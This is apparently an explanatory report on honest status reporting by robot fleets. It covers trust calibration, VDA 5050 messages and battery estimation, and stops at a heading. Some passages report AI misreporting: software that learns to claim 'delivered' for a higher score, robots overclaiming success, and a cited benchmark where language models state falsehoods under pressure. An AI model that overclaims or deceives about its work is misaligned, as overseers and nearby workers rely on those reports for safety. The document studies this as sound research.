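# Honest status reporting by robot fleets that work alongside people

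## What an honest status report is, and when trust fits it

Mobile robots carry goods through warehouses, parts through factories, and meals, linen and medicines through hospitals. They give status reports as they work. A status report is any message, light, sound, spoken sentence or display that informs people or software about a robot's condition or plans, such as how much charge its battery holds, whether a part has failed, whether a delivery has arrived, or which way it will turn next. Fleet control software sends the robots orders and receives their status messages, and a supervisor may follow both on a screen. Coworkers, the people who work near the robots without supervising them, usually get much less information. They see a coloured light, hear a tone or a short sentence, and watch where the robot moves. They use these cues to decide whether to step in front of it, wait for it, or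 fetch the item themselves.

Bad information from a machine may have contributed to the death of Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, in January 1979. The plant kept castings in a five-story system built by a division of Litton Industries, in which one-ton carts with mechanical arms stored and retrieved parts. Williams had climbed into the racks when one of these machines struck him in the head. Accounts differ on why he was there. According to trial testimony reported in The Michigan Daily's *Family of robot victim wins suit* (1983), the system had been giving workers apparently wrong counts of the parts on the shelves, so someone asked Williams to get parts by hand. The family's attorneys also said the machine had been working too slowly. *Robot Firm Liable in Death* (Kiska, 1983) reports their claim that the robot was malfunctioning and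 too slow, but does not mention wrong counts. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), he went in "to investigate a malfunction", which fits either account. Both could be true, but only the wrong counts would be a false report by the machine.

The machine also gave no sign that it was moving. Kiska writes that it worked silently and kept running for about 30 minutes while Williams lay dead, until colleagues noticed he was missing. The attorneys argued that it should have had devices to warn workers. A jury awarded the family $10 million. Litton denied that its equipment was at fault and later settled for less, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989).

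### How a report reaches a decision

A robot's real state is its actual condition, as an independent measurement would find it. The robot estimates that state from its sensors and encodes the estimate in a message, whose fields limit what the robot can report. A lamp, loudspeaker or screen presents part of the message. The coworker forms a belief from what they see or hear and acts on it.

Suppose a hospital robot is parked outside a ward, and a fault in its motor controller occasionally restarts the wheels without a command. A nurse sees the robot's green lamp, concludes that it will stay still, and kneels in front of it to pick up a dropped tray. The lamp could have misled her in five ways.

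The robot's estimate may be wrong. If the wheel sensor does not register very short restarts, the software will conclude that the controller is sound, and every later step will repeat the error. Or the estimate may be reasonable but the display may overstate its certainty. If the software puts the chance that the robot will stay put at 80 percent and the lamp has only red and green, the lamp shows green. A report can also leave out relevant information. The diagnostic log may hold three unexplained restarts since the morning, but the message has no field for them and nobody on the corridor can read the log. A report can also go out of date. If the controller passed a self-test at six o'clock and the wireless link dropped soon after, the lamp at noon still shows the six o'clock result, which was true when the robot sent it. Finally, a person may misread an accurate report, for example when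 the maker uses green for "ready to drive" and the nurse takes it to mean "safe to pass".

It matters which of these has happened, because each needs a different repair. A better wheel sensor won't help a nurse who misunderstands the colour code. The causes are also hard to tell apart from the outside. A wrong parts count like the one in the Williams testimony could come from a bad estimate, or from a correct count that nobody updated after a casting moved, and the screen would show the same number either way. The silent cart, by contrast, was clearly an omission.

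### Error, overclaiming and deception

A report can be false without being dishonest. Suppose a robot reports that it has delivered a box to a table. If its weight sensor registered the box leaving, but the box had caught on the robot's frame, the report is an honest error because the evidence supported it. If the robot ran its unloading routine and never checked the weight, the report is overclaiming, which means reporting a better condition, or more success, than the robot's evidence supports. It is overclaiming even if the box did arrive. It is worse if the sensor still registers the full weight of the box on board, but the robot reports "delivered" anyway and people believe it. That is deception, which means a report that contradicts or hides what the system's own evidence shows and leads people to a false belief. This definition applies whether an engineer wrote the rule that produces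 the message or the software learned in training that "delivered" earns a higher score.

Ordinary definitions of lying also require a speaker who believes one thing, says another and means to mislead, and it is an open question whether any machine does that. Research on language models, the text-producing software that some robots now use to speak, offers a way to measure honesty without settling that question. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, treated a model's "belief" as the answer it gives to neutral questions, provided that it answers related questions consistently. They then pressured the model to state something false. They measured honesty by comparing the statement with the belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth. They left open whether models believe things in the human sense.

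Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (a correlation of −0.60). Those models are from early 2025 and earlier, and none of them drove a robot, so the figures don't describe current robot fleets. The distinction between accuracy and honesty still applies. A fleet with better sensors will make fewer honest errors, but it may overclaim just as much as before.

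For a robot, recorded evidence can take the place of belief. This evidence is the sensor readings, estimates and time stamps that the system held when it sent the report. An honest status report claims no more than that evidence supports, conveys how certain the estimate is, and includes what the coworker needs for the decision at hand. An investigator with the logs can check this without a theory of machine minds. The requirement to include what the coworker needs goes beyond Ren and colleagues, who counted only explicit falsehoods and set omissions aside. Status reports cannot set omissions aside, because a lamp leaves out nearly everything and the danger often lies in what it leaves out. Spoken reports carry a different risk, since a language model's explanations can be fluent and convincing but fail to reflect what went on inside the system, as Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) warn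 in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*.

A test based on evidence partly rewards ignorance, since a manufacturer that leaves out the weight sensor will never hold a reading that contradicts "delivered". Without the sensor, the report is overclaiming, which is less serious than deception but still a fault, because the robot has no evidence that the box arrived.

Philosophers of robotics have defined deception differently. In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher says that a robot deceives when its speech, behaviour or appearance misleads the people who deal with it, and that the purpose behind this is often the designer's. Taken alone, this definition would count a robot as deceptive even if it misled people only because of a broken sensor. But it rightly includes appearance, which message logs don't record. If a robot's painted eyes seem to follow a coworker, they suggest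 that it has detected her, whether or not its sensors have.

Danaher considers it worse for a robot to conceal a capacity it has than to feign one it lacks, and calls the concealment a form of betrayal. Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, argue that a robot can disappoint people but cannot betray them, because betrayal takes self-interest and an intention to harm. This disagreement over the word "betrayal" matters little for status reports. Danaher's ranking may suit companion robots that feign affection, but a heavy cart that feigns the ability to see people is more dangerous than one that conceals it. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) similarly argues that feigned abilities in social robots can lead people to overestimate the machines and trust them too much.

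### Trust that matches the robot

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) reviewed research on why people rely on machines when they should not, and refuse to when they should. It defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is behaviour. A person relies on a robot by acting on the assumption that it is working properly, for example because it reports no fault. Someone can trust a machine without relying on it, for example when they have no time to start it, so a questionnaire about trust cannot replace measures of what coworkers do.

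Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in a robot matches the robot's reliability in a given situation. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the robot's capability. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Undertrust, which they call distrust, is trust that falls short of what the machine can do. For example, operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) notes that undertrust reduces a team's efficiency, while overtrust reduces its safety.

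Two more terms from Lee and See are important for fleets. Resolution is how finely a person's trust separates better machines from worse ones. Specificity is how closely it follows a particular function or moment. A coworker who trusts "the robots" as a group has neither. If forty identical carts pass her every day and one is faulty, she trusts that one because of the other thirty-nine's record. After seeing a hundred smooth dockings, she may also trust the robots' fault lamps, although smooth docking is no evidence that the lamps work.

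Designers should therefore aim to match people's trust to the robot's reliability, rather than simply increase it. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends reducing overtrust by showing people the conditions under which a robot may fail, and reducing undertrust by demonstrating what it can do. Honest status reports can help with both if they change when the robot's reliability changes.

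### When to rely on a report

Reports that state a probability make the match easier to check. A report is calibrated if, among all the reports that state probability *p*, a share *p* turn out true:

P(true | stated probability = *p*) = *p*

If a fleet's reports are calibrated, about 180 of every 200 deliveries given a 90 percent chance of being on time will be on time. Calibration is necessary but is of little help to a coworker by itself. A fleet that is on time 90 percent of the time could put "90 percent" on every report and be perfectly calibrated, but the reports would not show which robots were likely to be late. The average can also hide local errors. For example, 90 percent may be far too high in a corridor with a poor wireless signal.

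How high must *p* be before a coworker should act on the report? Let *b* be the benefit of relying on it if it is true, and *h* the harm of relying on it if it is false, both measured against not relying, which counts as zero. The expected value of relying is *pb* − (1 − *p*)*h*. This is above zero when *pb* + *ph* > *h*, and so the coworker should rely only if

*p* > *h* / (*h* + *b*)

Suppose a robot reports that a box is waiting at a packing station. A worker who walks straight there saves three minutes if the report is true and wastes two if it is false. Going is worthwhile on average if the probability that the report is true is above a threshold of 2/(2 + 3), or 0.4. If the robot gives a calibrated probability of 0.9, she gains two and a half minutes on average by going, and checking first would make little sense.

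The numbers are different for the nurse who kneels in front of the parked robot. Suppose she saves one unit of effort by not walking round it, and an injury would be a loss of 999 units. The threshold is 999/(999 + 1), so *p* must exceed 0.999. If the report is right 99 times in 100, which most people would call reliable, she will lose nine units on average each time she acts on it.

The formula has limits. It takes the true probability, so a robot that overclaims by stating 0.9999 has not met the threshold. It also puts minutes and injuries on one scale, and it ignores that the employer may collect most of the saved minutes while the coworker bears the injury. A deeper problem, which Benk and Sokol (2026) raise in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, is that this kind of reasoning, and trust calibration with it, suits only decisions whose possible states and consequences people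 can list in advance. People can list them for a box at a packing station, but may not be able to for a crowded corridor during an emergency, where it may be sensible to wait or ask someone before weighing any report.

### Why protective stops must not depend on status reports

A protective stop halts a robot when a person comes too close or enters its working area. The stop needs a basis other than the robot's reports about itself. To conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one report in 1,000 is false, a tester would need about 3,000 independent reports in a row without a false one, under the conditions in which people will use them. Few coworkers or employers will have such a record. Even reports that are right 999 times in 1,000 do not protect someone who acts on them every day, because over 1,000 such decisions the chance of at least one false report is about 63 percent.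 These figures cover only whether a report is true, and a nurse can still misread a true one.

A scanner that detects her and cuts power to the wheels avoids most of this. It works even if the motor controller's self-test is wrong, the wireless link is down, or she misunderstands what green means. It can also fail, but engineers can test it separately, and it won't necessarily fail when a report is false. In the Williams litigation, Litton asserted that Ford had agreed to keep workers out of the storage area unless the lock-out, which shuts the machine down, was on. The Michigan Supreme Court decided the case on indemnity law and did not rule on whether Ford had broken such a promise. If the lock-out had been on, though, the cart would not have moved, however wrong the parts counts were.

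People can bypass such barriers. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) recounts how a robot's arm crushed Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, in 1981 after he climbed over a fence that would have cut the robot's power if he had opened it. That is a reason to make barriers harder to bypass, not to replace them with status lamps. Status reports can still add protection, provided that a reported fault can trigger a stop but a report that all is well can never cancel one.

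## How a robot's status reaches fleet control and the people nearby

The messages fleet control receives and the signals coworkers notice are both based on the robot's internal estimates. Each conveys only part of those estimates, so a supervisor and a coworker may believe different things about the same robot.

VDA 5050 is an open interface for messages between robots and fleet control, and it lets one fleet control system run robots from several manufacturers. Two German industry associations develop it, VDA for carmakers and VDMA for machine builders. VDA (2026) announced version 3.0 in April 2026, and the specification is VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026). Its use is voluntary. IFL, the Karlsruhe institute that leads the technical work, explains in *What is the VDA 5050?* that the interface is not a safety standard and that robots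 must comply with local safety standards separately. The interface covers only the messages, not the design of the supervisor's screen or the robot's lamps.

A robot sends each message to a broker, a server that forwards it to subscribed programs. Fleet control gets most of its information about a robot from the state message, which combines battery data, errors and progress on the current order so that they all describe the same moment.

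### What the state message contains

The power supply fields include the state of charge as a percentage, the battery's voltage, current and health, the distance the robot can still drive, and whether it is charging. The percentage is an estimate, and the robot sends it without a margin of error.

The operating mode shows who controls the robot. In AUTOMATIC mode, fleet control directs the robot. In SEMIAUTOMATIC mode, fleet control still gives the orders, but the speed depends on the robot's control panel. In INTERVENED mode, a person can steer while the robot keeps its order for later, and in MANUAL mode the robot deletes its order. The other modes are STARTUP, SERVICE and, for jobs such as mapping a building, TEACH_IN.

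For each step of an order, such as picking up or dropping a load, the robot reports an action state: waiting, initializing, running, paused, retriable, finished or failed. Whether "finished" is true depends on what the robot checked. A step that someone cancels usually ends as "failed", so a count of failed steps can include cancellations as well as faults.

The safety state has two fields. One shows whether an emergency stop is active and, if so, whether someone must release it at the robot or remotely. The other shows whether something has entered the protective field, the zone around the robot that triggers a protective stop.

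Robots that plan their own routes also send two paths. The planned path is a curve that covers at least the part of the route that fleet control has released for driving. The intermediate path is a series of points within range of the robot's sensors, with an estimated arrival time at each. Coworkers in the corridor don't see either path, although they are the people most likely to be in the robot's way.

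Errors come in four levels:

| Level | Can the robot continue its order? | Can it take a new order? | VDA's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARNING | Yes | Yes | A dirty laser scanner |
| URGENT | Yes | Yes | A low battery |
| CRITICAL | No | Yes | Trying to pick up an object that is not there |
| FATAL | No | No | Losing localization, so that the robot no longer knows where it is |

WARNING and URGENT differ only in how soon someone should attend to the problem. Version 2.1, set out in VDA's *Interface for the communication between automated guided vehicles and a master control* (2024), had only WARNING and FATAL, so it had no level for a robot that could still drive but needed help soon.

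The older version also gave a contaminated laser scanner as an example of a FATAL error, whereas the current one gives a dirty scanner as an example of a WARNING. VDA may have had different sensors or amounts of dirt in mind. Even so, in a fleet that mixes the two versions, one robot could report as fatal what another reports as a warning, and both could be following their specification. A supervisor's screen can account for the difference because every message includes the version number.

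VDA also lists 22 predefined error types. Most concern orders, maps and zones, and none covers a failed motor, brake or battery. Manufacturers can add their own types for these, but fleet control may not recognise them. In that case, it has only the error level and any explanation the manufacturer has written.

### Valid messages that mislead

A message can follow every rule of the interface and still mislead. VDA defines an empty error list as meaning that the robot "has no active errors", but a robot can list only the errors it has detected, so a supervisor should read an empty list as "no known errors". For example, the hospital robot whose wheel sensor missed the short restarts would send a valid message with an empty error list.

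An error list that isn't empty can also be misleading. If a robot cannot reach a point on its route, it keeps that error in the list until it accepts a new order, even if someone clears the route a minute later. A long list may also be incomplete, because a manufacturer can cap the number of errors in one message.

The rule for loads is better than the rule for errors because it lets fleet control distinguish "none" from "unknown", which the error list does not. A robot that cannot detect whether it is carrying anything must leave out the load field, while an empty load list means that the robot has checked and is carrying nothing.

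The charging field combines charging status with availability. A robot sends "true" when it is charging, and may send "false" only if it is not charging and is available to take orders. Neither value is valid for a robot that a coworker is driving by hand. The robot is running on its battery, so "true" would be wrong, and fleet control may not send it orders in MANUAL mode, so the rule forbids "false".

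VDA probably wrote the condition for robots at a charger, which may need time to disconnect before they can work. But a manufacturer that applied it literally would send "true" even when the robot's current sensor showed the battery draining. If a supervisor believed the message, it would count as deception under the earlier definition, even though the manufacturer had only followed the rule. In version 2.1, "false" meant only that the robot was not charging.

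Some of the battery percentages that robots report are not measurements. A permanently powered robot must report a charge of 100 percent, which looks the same on a screen as a full battery. Under version 2.1, a robot that could distinguish only good and bad battery levels reported them as 80 and 20 percent. A supervisor would see the charge stay at 80 percent for hours and then suddenly drop to 20, and might suspect a damaged battery.

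During start-up, fields in the state message may be incomplete or invalid. STARTUP is the only mode for which VDA marks the message's content as not valid, so a screen that doesn't take the mode into account could show an old position as current. Version 2.1 had no start-up mode and therefore no such marker.

The position fields give fleet control little usable information about certainty. A robot reports that it is "localized" if its coordinates can be trusted, and it may withdraw this only when it can no longer determine its position at all. It can add a localization score between 0 and 1 and a deviation range in metres, but both are only for logging and display. If the score falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and the possible deviation grows to two metres, the robot still counts as localized, and fleet control may not use the score to keep other robots away from it.

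This restriction has some justification, because VDA does not define how to calculate the score. A 0.7 from one manufacturer may mean something different from a 0.7 from another, and neither is a calibrated probability. But the restriction has a similar effect to the red and green lamp in the hospital corridor, because fleet control receives a doubtful estimate as a plain "yes".

People working near a robot sometimes get information that the standard status fields leave out. For example, some robots sometimes mute their protective fields, so that the fields temporarily don't trigger a stop. When a MiR robot does this, all its signal lights flash and it plays a warning sound, according to *Light indicators and speaker*, the manufacturer's guide to its robots' signals. VDA's safety state has no value for a muted field. A manufacturer can report the muting in a free-form information message,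 but fleet control is allowed to use such messages only for display and debugging.

### How old a report can be

A robot must send a state message when certain events occur, and otherwise at least every 30 seconds. Suppose it passes one point on its route and then drives down a long, straight aisle at 1.5 metres per second. If nothing else happens, it can travel

1.5 m/s × 30 s = 45 m

before the next message. Just before that message arrives, a screen that relies on state messages alone will show the robot 45 metres behind its real position.

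Many events shorten the gap. The robot must send a message when it

- receives an order, passes a point on its route, or picks up or drops a load;
- starts or stops driving, pauses, or changes its operating mode;
- adds or removes an error, or registers a change in its safety state;
- starts or stops charging, or moves an action to a new state.

Changes in position, speed, battery percentage and localization score are not on VDA's list of events that trigger a message. A battery can drain from 40 to 15 percent without triggering one, although other events usually will. Placing route points closer together makes messages more frequent. Robots can also send their position and path at a higher rate on a separate channel for displays, but this is optional.

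Messages can also go missing. The robot sends state messages on a "best effort" basis, which means it gets no confirmation and does not resend them. If the network drops one of the regular messages, the gap grows to 60 seconds and the possible error to 90 metres. Messages carry consecutive numbers, so fleet control can detect the loss, but only once a later message arrives.

A recent message may still contain an old reading. VDA's state message has a single time stamp for the whole message, so it does not show when the robot last measured its battery or checked its load. The MassRobotics standard, another open interface for mobile robots, is more specific, with a time stamp that Choi describes as identifying when the data was collected.

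When a robot connects, it leaves a "connection broken" message with the broker, which publishes it if the robot disconnects without signing off. This message can come late because MQTT, the messaging protocol that VDA 5050 uses, has a "keep alive" period, the longest time a robot may stay silent. Under the rules reproduced in Solace's *Appendix B. Mandatory normative statements (non normative)*, the broker must disconnect a robot after one and a half times that period without receiving anything from it. With a period of 60 seconds, that is 90 seconds, in which a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers 135 metres. Fleet control can detect the break sooner by timing the state messages, since more than 30 seconds without one already suggests a problem.

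The announcement's time stamp is also misleading because the robot wrote the message when it connected, which may have been hours before the link failed. If a screen copied that time, a supervisor could think the robot had been out of contact since six in the morning even though the link failed at noon.

A working connection doesn't show that a robot is healthy, and the VDA 5050 standard instructs fleet control not to use connection messages as a health check. State messages can also stop without a fault. A robot in hibernation, an energy-saving mode introduced in version 3.0, stays connected and must not move, but it no longer needs to send state messages.

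A robot that has lost its connection may well be moving, because it keeps its order and drives on to the last point that fleet control released. Suppose a nurse phones the supervisor to ask whether the robot by the linen room will stay parked. In its last message, 80 seconds ago, the robot reported that it was not driving. It may have set off since, and its update may not have arrived. If the screen still shows "parked", the supervisor will assure the nurse without evidence that the robot will stay there. Showing "stopped" or "driving" would be just as unfounded.

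The screen should therefore show the robot's condition as "unknown", with the last report and its age beside it. It can also mark the stretch from the last point the robot reported passing to the last point fleet control had cleared it to travel to, since the robot is probably somewhere on that stretch unless someone has moved it by hand. Bear Robotics, which makes serving robots, has an "unknown" value in its interface for a connection state that the system did not return, and a separate value for a robot that is offline or unreachable.

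### A low battery, from the robot to the corridor

Suppose a hospital robot's charge falls to 12 percent and its software adds an URGENT error to the list. This change immediately triggers a state message. VDA gives "low battery" as an example of an URGENT problem but does not include it among the predefined error types, so the manufacturer must invent a name for it. The message can include the estimated driving range, but it does not show how uncertain that estimate is.

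The supervisor may not see the warning as the robot sent it. Many sites pass status through additional software, such as Open-RMF, an open-source system that coordinates robots from different manufacturers. A small program called an adapter, written for each type of robot, translates the messages. In ROS's *Class EasyFullControl::RobotState*, the basic robot state consists of the map, position and battery charge, so the driving range is lost unless the adapter sends it another way.

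The adapter also changes how urgent a problem appears. Open-RMF's *Class RobotUpdateHandle* has three tiers for problems. "Info" needs no special attention, "Warning" is for something unusual that might need attention, and "Error" is for a critical failure that needs an operator immediately. VDA's URGENT level matches none of them, because the robot needs attention immediately but can keep working. If the adapter's programmer maps it to "Warning", the supervisor may put the problem off. Mapping it to "Error" makes a working robot look broken, and supervisors who see this often may stop responding quickly to errors.

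If the robot has lights like those in MiR's guide, the coworker gets no warning that the battery is at 12 percent. The lights' only low-battery signal, flashing red at the ends of the light bands, appears at 0 to 1 percent. At 12 percent, the bands show the usual pattern for driving to a destination. A nurse might put an urgent blood sample on board just before fleet control sends the robot to a charger, since VDA allows charging orders to interrupt transport orders. The nurse would not know that the battery is low, and the supervisor, who does, may not know about the sample.

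Manufacturers can give coworkers more than this. *Care-O-bot 4 Signals* lists separate signals for a service robot's low, empty and critical battery states. But if fleet control manages charging well, most low batteries will never affect the nurse. She needs to know whether this robot will deliver the sample in time, rather than its battery percentage, and neither a warning light nor VDA's battery fields directly show whether it will.

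### A lost position, from the robot to the corridor

If the robot's sensor readings no longer match its map, it must stop driving automatically, report that it is not localized, and add a localization error at the FATAL level. This again triggers a message at once. The message may still contain coordinates, but fleet control must not trust them. A screen that draws them without checking the "localized" field may show the robot in the wrong place.

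Open-RMF makes it difficult to display a robot whose position is unknown. In the forum thread *Recommended way to represent robot initialization failures in RMF Web*, a developer describes robots that cannot determine their position at start-up. The adapter adds a robot to the fleet only once it has a position, so these robots never appear on the dashboard, and a supervisor could easily mistake the robots shown there for the whole fleet.

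According to the reply, the software assumes that a best guess of a robot's location is always available. The reply recommends registering the robot at a fallback position, marking it "uninitialized" and withdrawing it from service so that it receives no tasks. This makes the failure visible, but it puts an icon on the map where the robot may not be. The reply says the next generation will have a state that better expresses "We don't know where the robot is right now". It also says that Open-RMF's robot statuses lack strict definitions, and that "uninitialized", "offline" or "error" could each make sense for such a robot, depending on the site.

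A supervisor who looks at tasks instead of robots may miss a robot's problem. In early 2023, dennis-thevara, who ran MiR robots with Open-RMF, reported in *Backpropagate robot state from vendor system to RMF core* that the dashboard correctly showed a stopped robot's error but still listed its delivery as "underway". Another participant replied that Open-RMF could not yet mark an ordinary driving task as blocked, and suggested logging the problem. The software may have changed since then, but the risk remains wherever one program tracks the robot and another tracks the delivery, because someone waiting for medicines will probably look at the delivery.

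The coworker on the floor sees that a robot has stopped. MiR's list of light patterns has one for "general error" and none for a lost position, so she cannot tell from the lights whether the robot is lost or has some other fault. MiR tells sites to train staff in what the lights mean, but that training cannot help her distinguish the two. Version 3.0 of VDA 5050 lets a robot send fleet control a written explanation of an error, with a hint about how to fix it, in several languages. That text could help the coworker, but she will see it only if someone passes it on or the robot has a screen that displays it.

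Unlike the supervisor, she knows where the robot actually is. VDA 5050 includes a command that replaces the robot's estimate of its position with coordinates from fleet control. If she can identify the robot and phone the supervisor, her description of the spot may be enough for the supervisor to choose those coordinates. The robot should then check the new position before accepting it, since a mistake over the phone would give fleet control another false report.

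## Reporting battery charge, battery health and remaining range

A robot has no sensor that measures the charge in its battery, so software estimates it from the voltage, current and temperature that the battery's electronics measure. The software also estimates battery health and remaining range, which people easily confuse with charge. State of charge is the charge left in the battery as a percentage of what it can hold now. State of health is what the battery can hold now as a percentage of what it held when new. Predicted range is an estimate of how far the robot can still drive. A fully charged battery in poor health may not hold enough charge to get the robot to the far end of the building.

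### Counting the current

The simplest method starts from a known charge, usually a full battery, and subtracts the current that flows out. *Koopman Spectral Analysis of Lithium-Ion Battery Dynamics* (2026) gives the formula for each step:

new charge = old charge − *ηI*Δ*t* / *Q*

Here charge is a fraction between 0 and 1, *I* is the current in amperes, Δ*t* is the time since the last reading in hours, and *Q* is the battery's capacity in ampere-hours (Ah). The efficiency *η* corrects for small losses, and the example below sets it to 1. Each step starts from the previous result, so an error in the starting charge persists and errors in the measured current accumulate.

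Suppose a robot's battery pack has a rated capacity of 50 Ah but has aged and now holds 40 Ah, so its health is 80 percent. The robot leaves the charger full and uses 25 Ah. If the software still assumes the rated capacity, it reports

1 − 25/50 = 50%

but the charge really left is

1 − 25/40 = 37.5%

Now suppose the current sensor also reads 0.1 A low for ten hours. It misses 1 Ah, so the software has counted 25 Ah when the robot has used 26. The screen still shows 50 percent, or 25 Ah remaining, but the battery holds only 14 Ah of its 40 Ah capacity, or 35 percent.

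The error is most serious when the battery is nearly empty. *Capacity Estimation of Lithium-ion Batteries Using Invariance Property* (2025) describes a 10 Ah battery that now holds 8 Ah and shows 20 percent when it is empty. The 50 Ah pack would also show 20 percent when empty, or 22 percent with the faulty sensor. If fleet control sends robots to charge at 20 percent, this one will stop in the corridor before it can charge, and a warning light that starts flashing at 1 percent, like MiR's, will never come on.

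*Operator-Theoretic Joint Estimation of Aging-Aware State of Charge* (2025) divides by the present capacity instead of the rated one, which removes most of this error. But this requires knowing the present capacity, and counting alone still cannot detect the sensor error.

### Correcting the count with voltage

The voltage of a rested battery falls as its charge falls, so software can also estimate charge by looking up the voltage on a curve. But drawing current lowers the voltage, which takes time to recover after the current stops, and working robots seldom rest for long. In *Estimating the Health and State of Charge of Each Cell*, Cornejo, Meyer-Schwickerath and colleagues (2026) found that rests of about a minute were too short for the voltage to settle fully in a storage system built from used battery cells. The curve also varies with chemistry, temperature and health (*Simultaneous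 improvement of control and estimation for battery management systems*, 2025), and it has plateaus where voltage changes little.

A Kalman filter combines the two methods. It first updates the charge by counting current. It then predicts the voltage that the battery should have at that charge, allowing for the drop that the current causes, and compares this with the measured voltage. Finally, it corrects the charge in proportion to the difference:

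corrected charge = predicted charge + *K* × (measured voltage − predicted voltage)

The gain *K* sets how far the voltage can move the estimate. When the filter estimates only the charge,

*K* = *PC* / (*C*²*P* + *R*)

where *P* is the variance of the charge estimate, *C* is the slope of the voltage curve and *R* is the variance of the voltage error. The gain is larger when the software is less sure of its count, and smaller when the voltage is noisy.

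In the example, the software predicts 50 percent charge and the battery is at 35 percent. Suppose the software gives its estimate a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the voltage falls by 5 millivolts for each percentage point of charge lost, and the voltage error has a standard deviation of 20 millivolts. The measured voltage is then 75 millivolts below the prediction, and the gain is about 0.17 percentage points per millivolt. One correction therefore lowers the estimate by 13 points, to 37 percent.

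Lithium iron phosphate batteries, a common type, have a long, nearly flat stretch in their voltage curve. If the voltage there falls by only 0.5 millivolts per percentage point of charge, one correction by the filter removes less than 1 point of the 15-point error. Repeating the correction many times averages out random voltage errors but not constant ones. At that rate, a constant error of 10 millivolts looks the same as a 20-point change in charge.

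Measured errors vary widely for this reason. In tests on lithium iron phosphate cells, *Residual Bias Compensation Dual Extended Kalman Filter for Physics-Based SOC Estimation* (2025) found that a standard filter's charge estimates had a typical error (root mean square) of 1.4 percentage points at 25 °C, 5.2 points at 0 °C and 4.6 points at 50 °C. A version that also estimated the constant voltage error reduced the average error to 0.2 points. The tests used a different driving pattern at each temperature, so temperature may not explain all of the difference.

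Cornejo and colleagues checked their filter against a separate current probe on 12 cells with a nominal capacity of 100 Ah each. The error stayed below 1 Ah for every cell over 12.5 hours. In a simulated test, they gave the software a wrong starting charge and a biased current sensor. Current counting drifted substantially, but the filter corrected both faults. These results come from stationary storage, and a robot's current probably changes more abruptly.

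### How age, cold, load and route affect each estimate

To estimate health, the software needs the present capacity, but robots rarely run from full to empty. *Health feature extraction from battery energy storage system field fault data* (2026) works from a partial discharge and two resting voltages:

capacity = charge drawn / fall in state of charge

If the pack delivers 25 Ah while its charge falls from 100 to 37.5 percent, its capacity is 25/0.625 = 40 Ah. But if a voltage error makes the final charge look like 42.5 percent, the calculated capacity is 43.5 Ah, and health appears to be 87 percent instead of 80. Both charge readings also come from a new battery's voltage curve, which Cornejo and colleagues say becomes unreliable as cells age.

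Range also depends on the journey. Suppose the robot uses 2.5 Ah per kilometre on level floors. If its software calculates that 25 Ah remain when only 14 Ah do, it will predict a range of 10 kilometres, but the robot can travel only 5.6. If a heavy trolley and a ramp raise consumption to 3.5 Ah per kilometre, the robot will stop after 4 kilometres.

| Condition | State of charge | State of health | Predicted range |
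|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Reads high if the software assumes the rated capacity | Reads high if the software doesn't update it | Reads high if the formula assumes a new battery |
| Cold | Drifts if the software uses a warm battery's resistance and voltage curve | Reads low if the test takes place in the cold, when the battery delivers less | Reads high if the formula assumes a warm building |
| Heavy load | Reads low if the software underestimates how far the current pulls the voltage down | Reads low if the voltage reaches its lower limit early and ends the test | Reads high if the formula assumes an average load |
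| Route | Drifts if the robot never rests or charges fully, because the count has no reset | Becomes less certain if short trips use only a small part of the battery | Reads high if the formula ignores ramps, detours and the trip to the charger |

Cold is a particular problem for robots that move between a refrigerated store and a packing hall. In the system that Cornejo and colleagues studied, a temperature rise from 15 to 35 °C changed the cells' resistance by about 50 to 60 percent, more than it varied from one cell to another. Software that doesn't correct for temperature could classify a cold battery as a worn one.

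### Overclaiming by design

Designers can also build overclaiming into a report. A range formula may assume a light load, a warm building and a route without ramps. Each assumption is true of some journeys, but a formula that always uses the favourable value will overstate the range on most journeys.

Rounding can have the same effect. If a display rounds up to the next 10 percent, a battery at 31 percent shows as 40. Rounding to the nearest 10 would sometimes show too much charge and sometimes too little. Too much precision also misleads. VDA's interface gives the predicted range in whole metres, which can make a rough guess look like a measurement.

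Hidden reserves are harder to judge. A display that reads zero while some charge remains understates the charge. But the reserve also makes it less risky for the designer to use optimistic readings higher up the scale, because fewer robots will stop when the forecast is wrong. A reserve can also hide ageing. Suppose a manufacturer locks away 10 Ah of a 60 Ah pack and releases it gradually as the cells wear out. The robot can use 50 Ah throughout, so a health figure based on usable capacity stays at 100 percent until the reserve is gone. The range estimate may be accurate the whole time, but the owner gets no warning that the battery is wearing out.

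Warranties give manufacturers a financial reason to report good battery health. Suppose a manufacturer promises to replace a battery if its health falls below 80 percent, and also writes the software that calculates health. VDA's interface expresses health as a whole number, so a battery at 79.6 percent could show as 80, and the owner would see no grounds for a claim.

The choice of method can make a much larger difference. Cornejo and colleagues examined 27 battery modules, each with 12 cells in series, so the weakest cell limits the whole module. They estimated each module's health twice, first from its individual cells and then by treating the module as one large cell. The second method gave higher figures for every module, by 4 to 16 percentage points for 25 of them and by 24 and 31 points for the two with a faulty cell. Its charge estimates were up to 23 points too high. It predicted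 the modules' voltage just as well as the first method, so checking the voltage predictions would not have revealed the problem. The exact health figures are less certain than the gap between the methods, because both methods required extrapolating beyond the measured voltages.

A manufacturer may make this mistake honestly if it records only the module's voltage. But if it has the cell readings and reports the more favorable average to avoid replacing batteries, it is hiding evidence, and it deceives any owners who believe the figure. The incentive alone doesn't prove that any robot manufacturer does this.

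### Tesla's range displays

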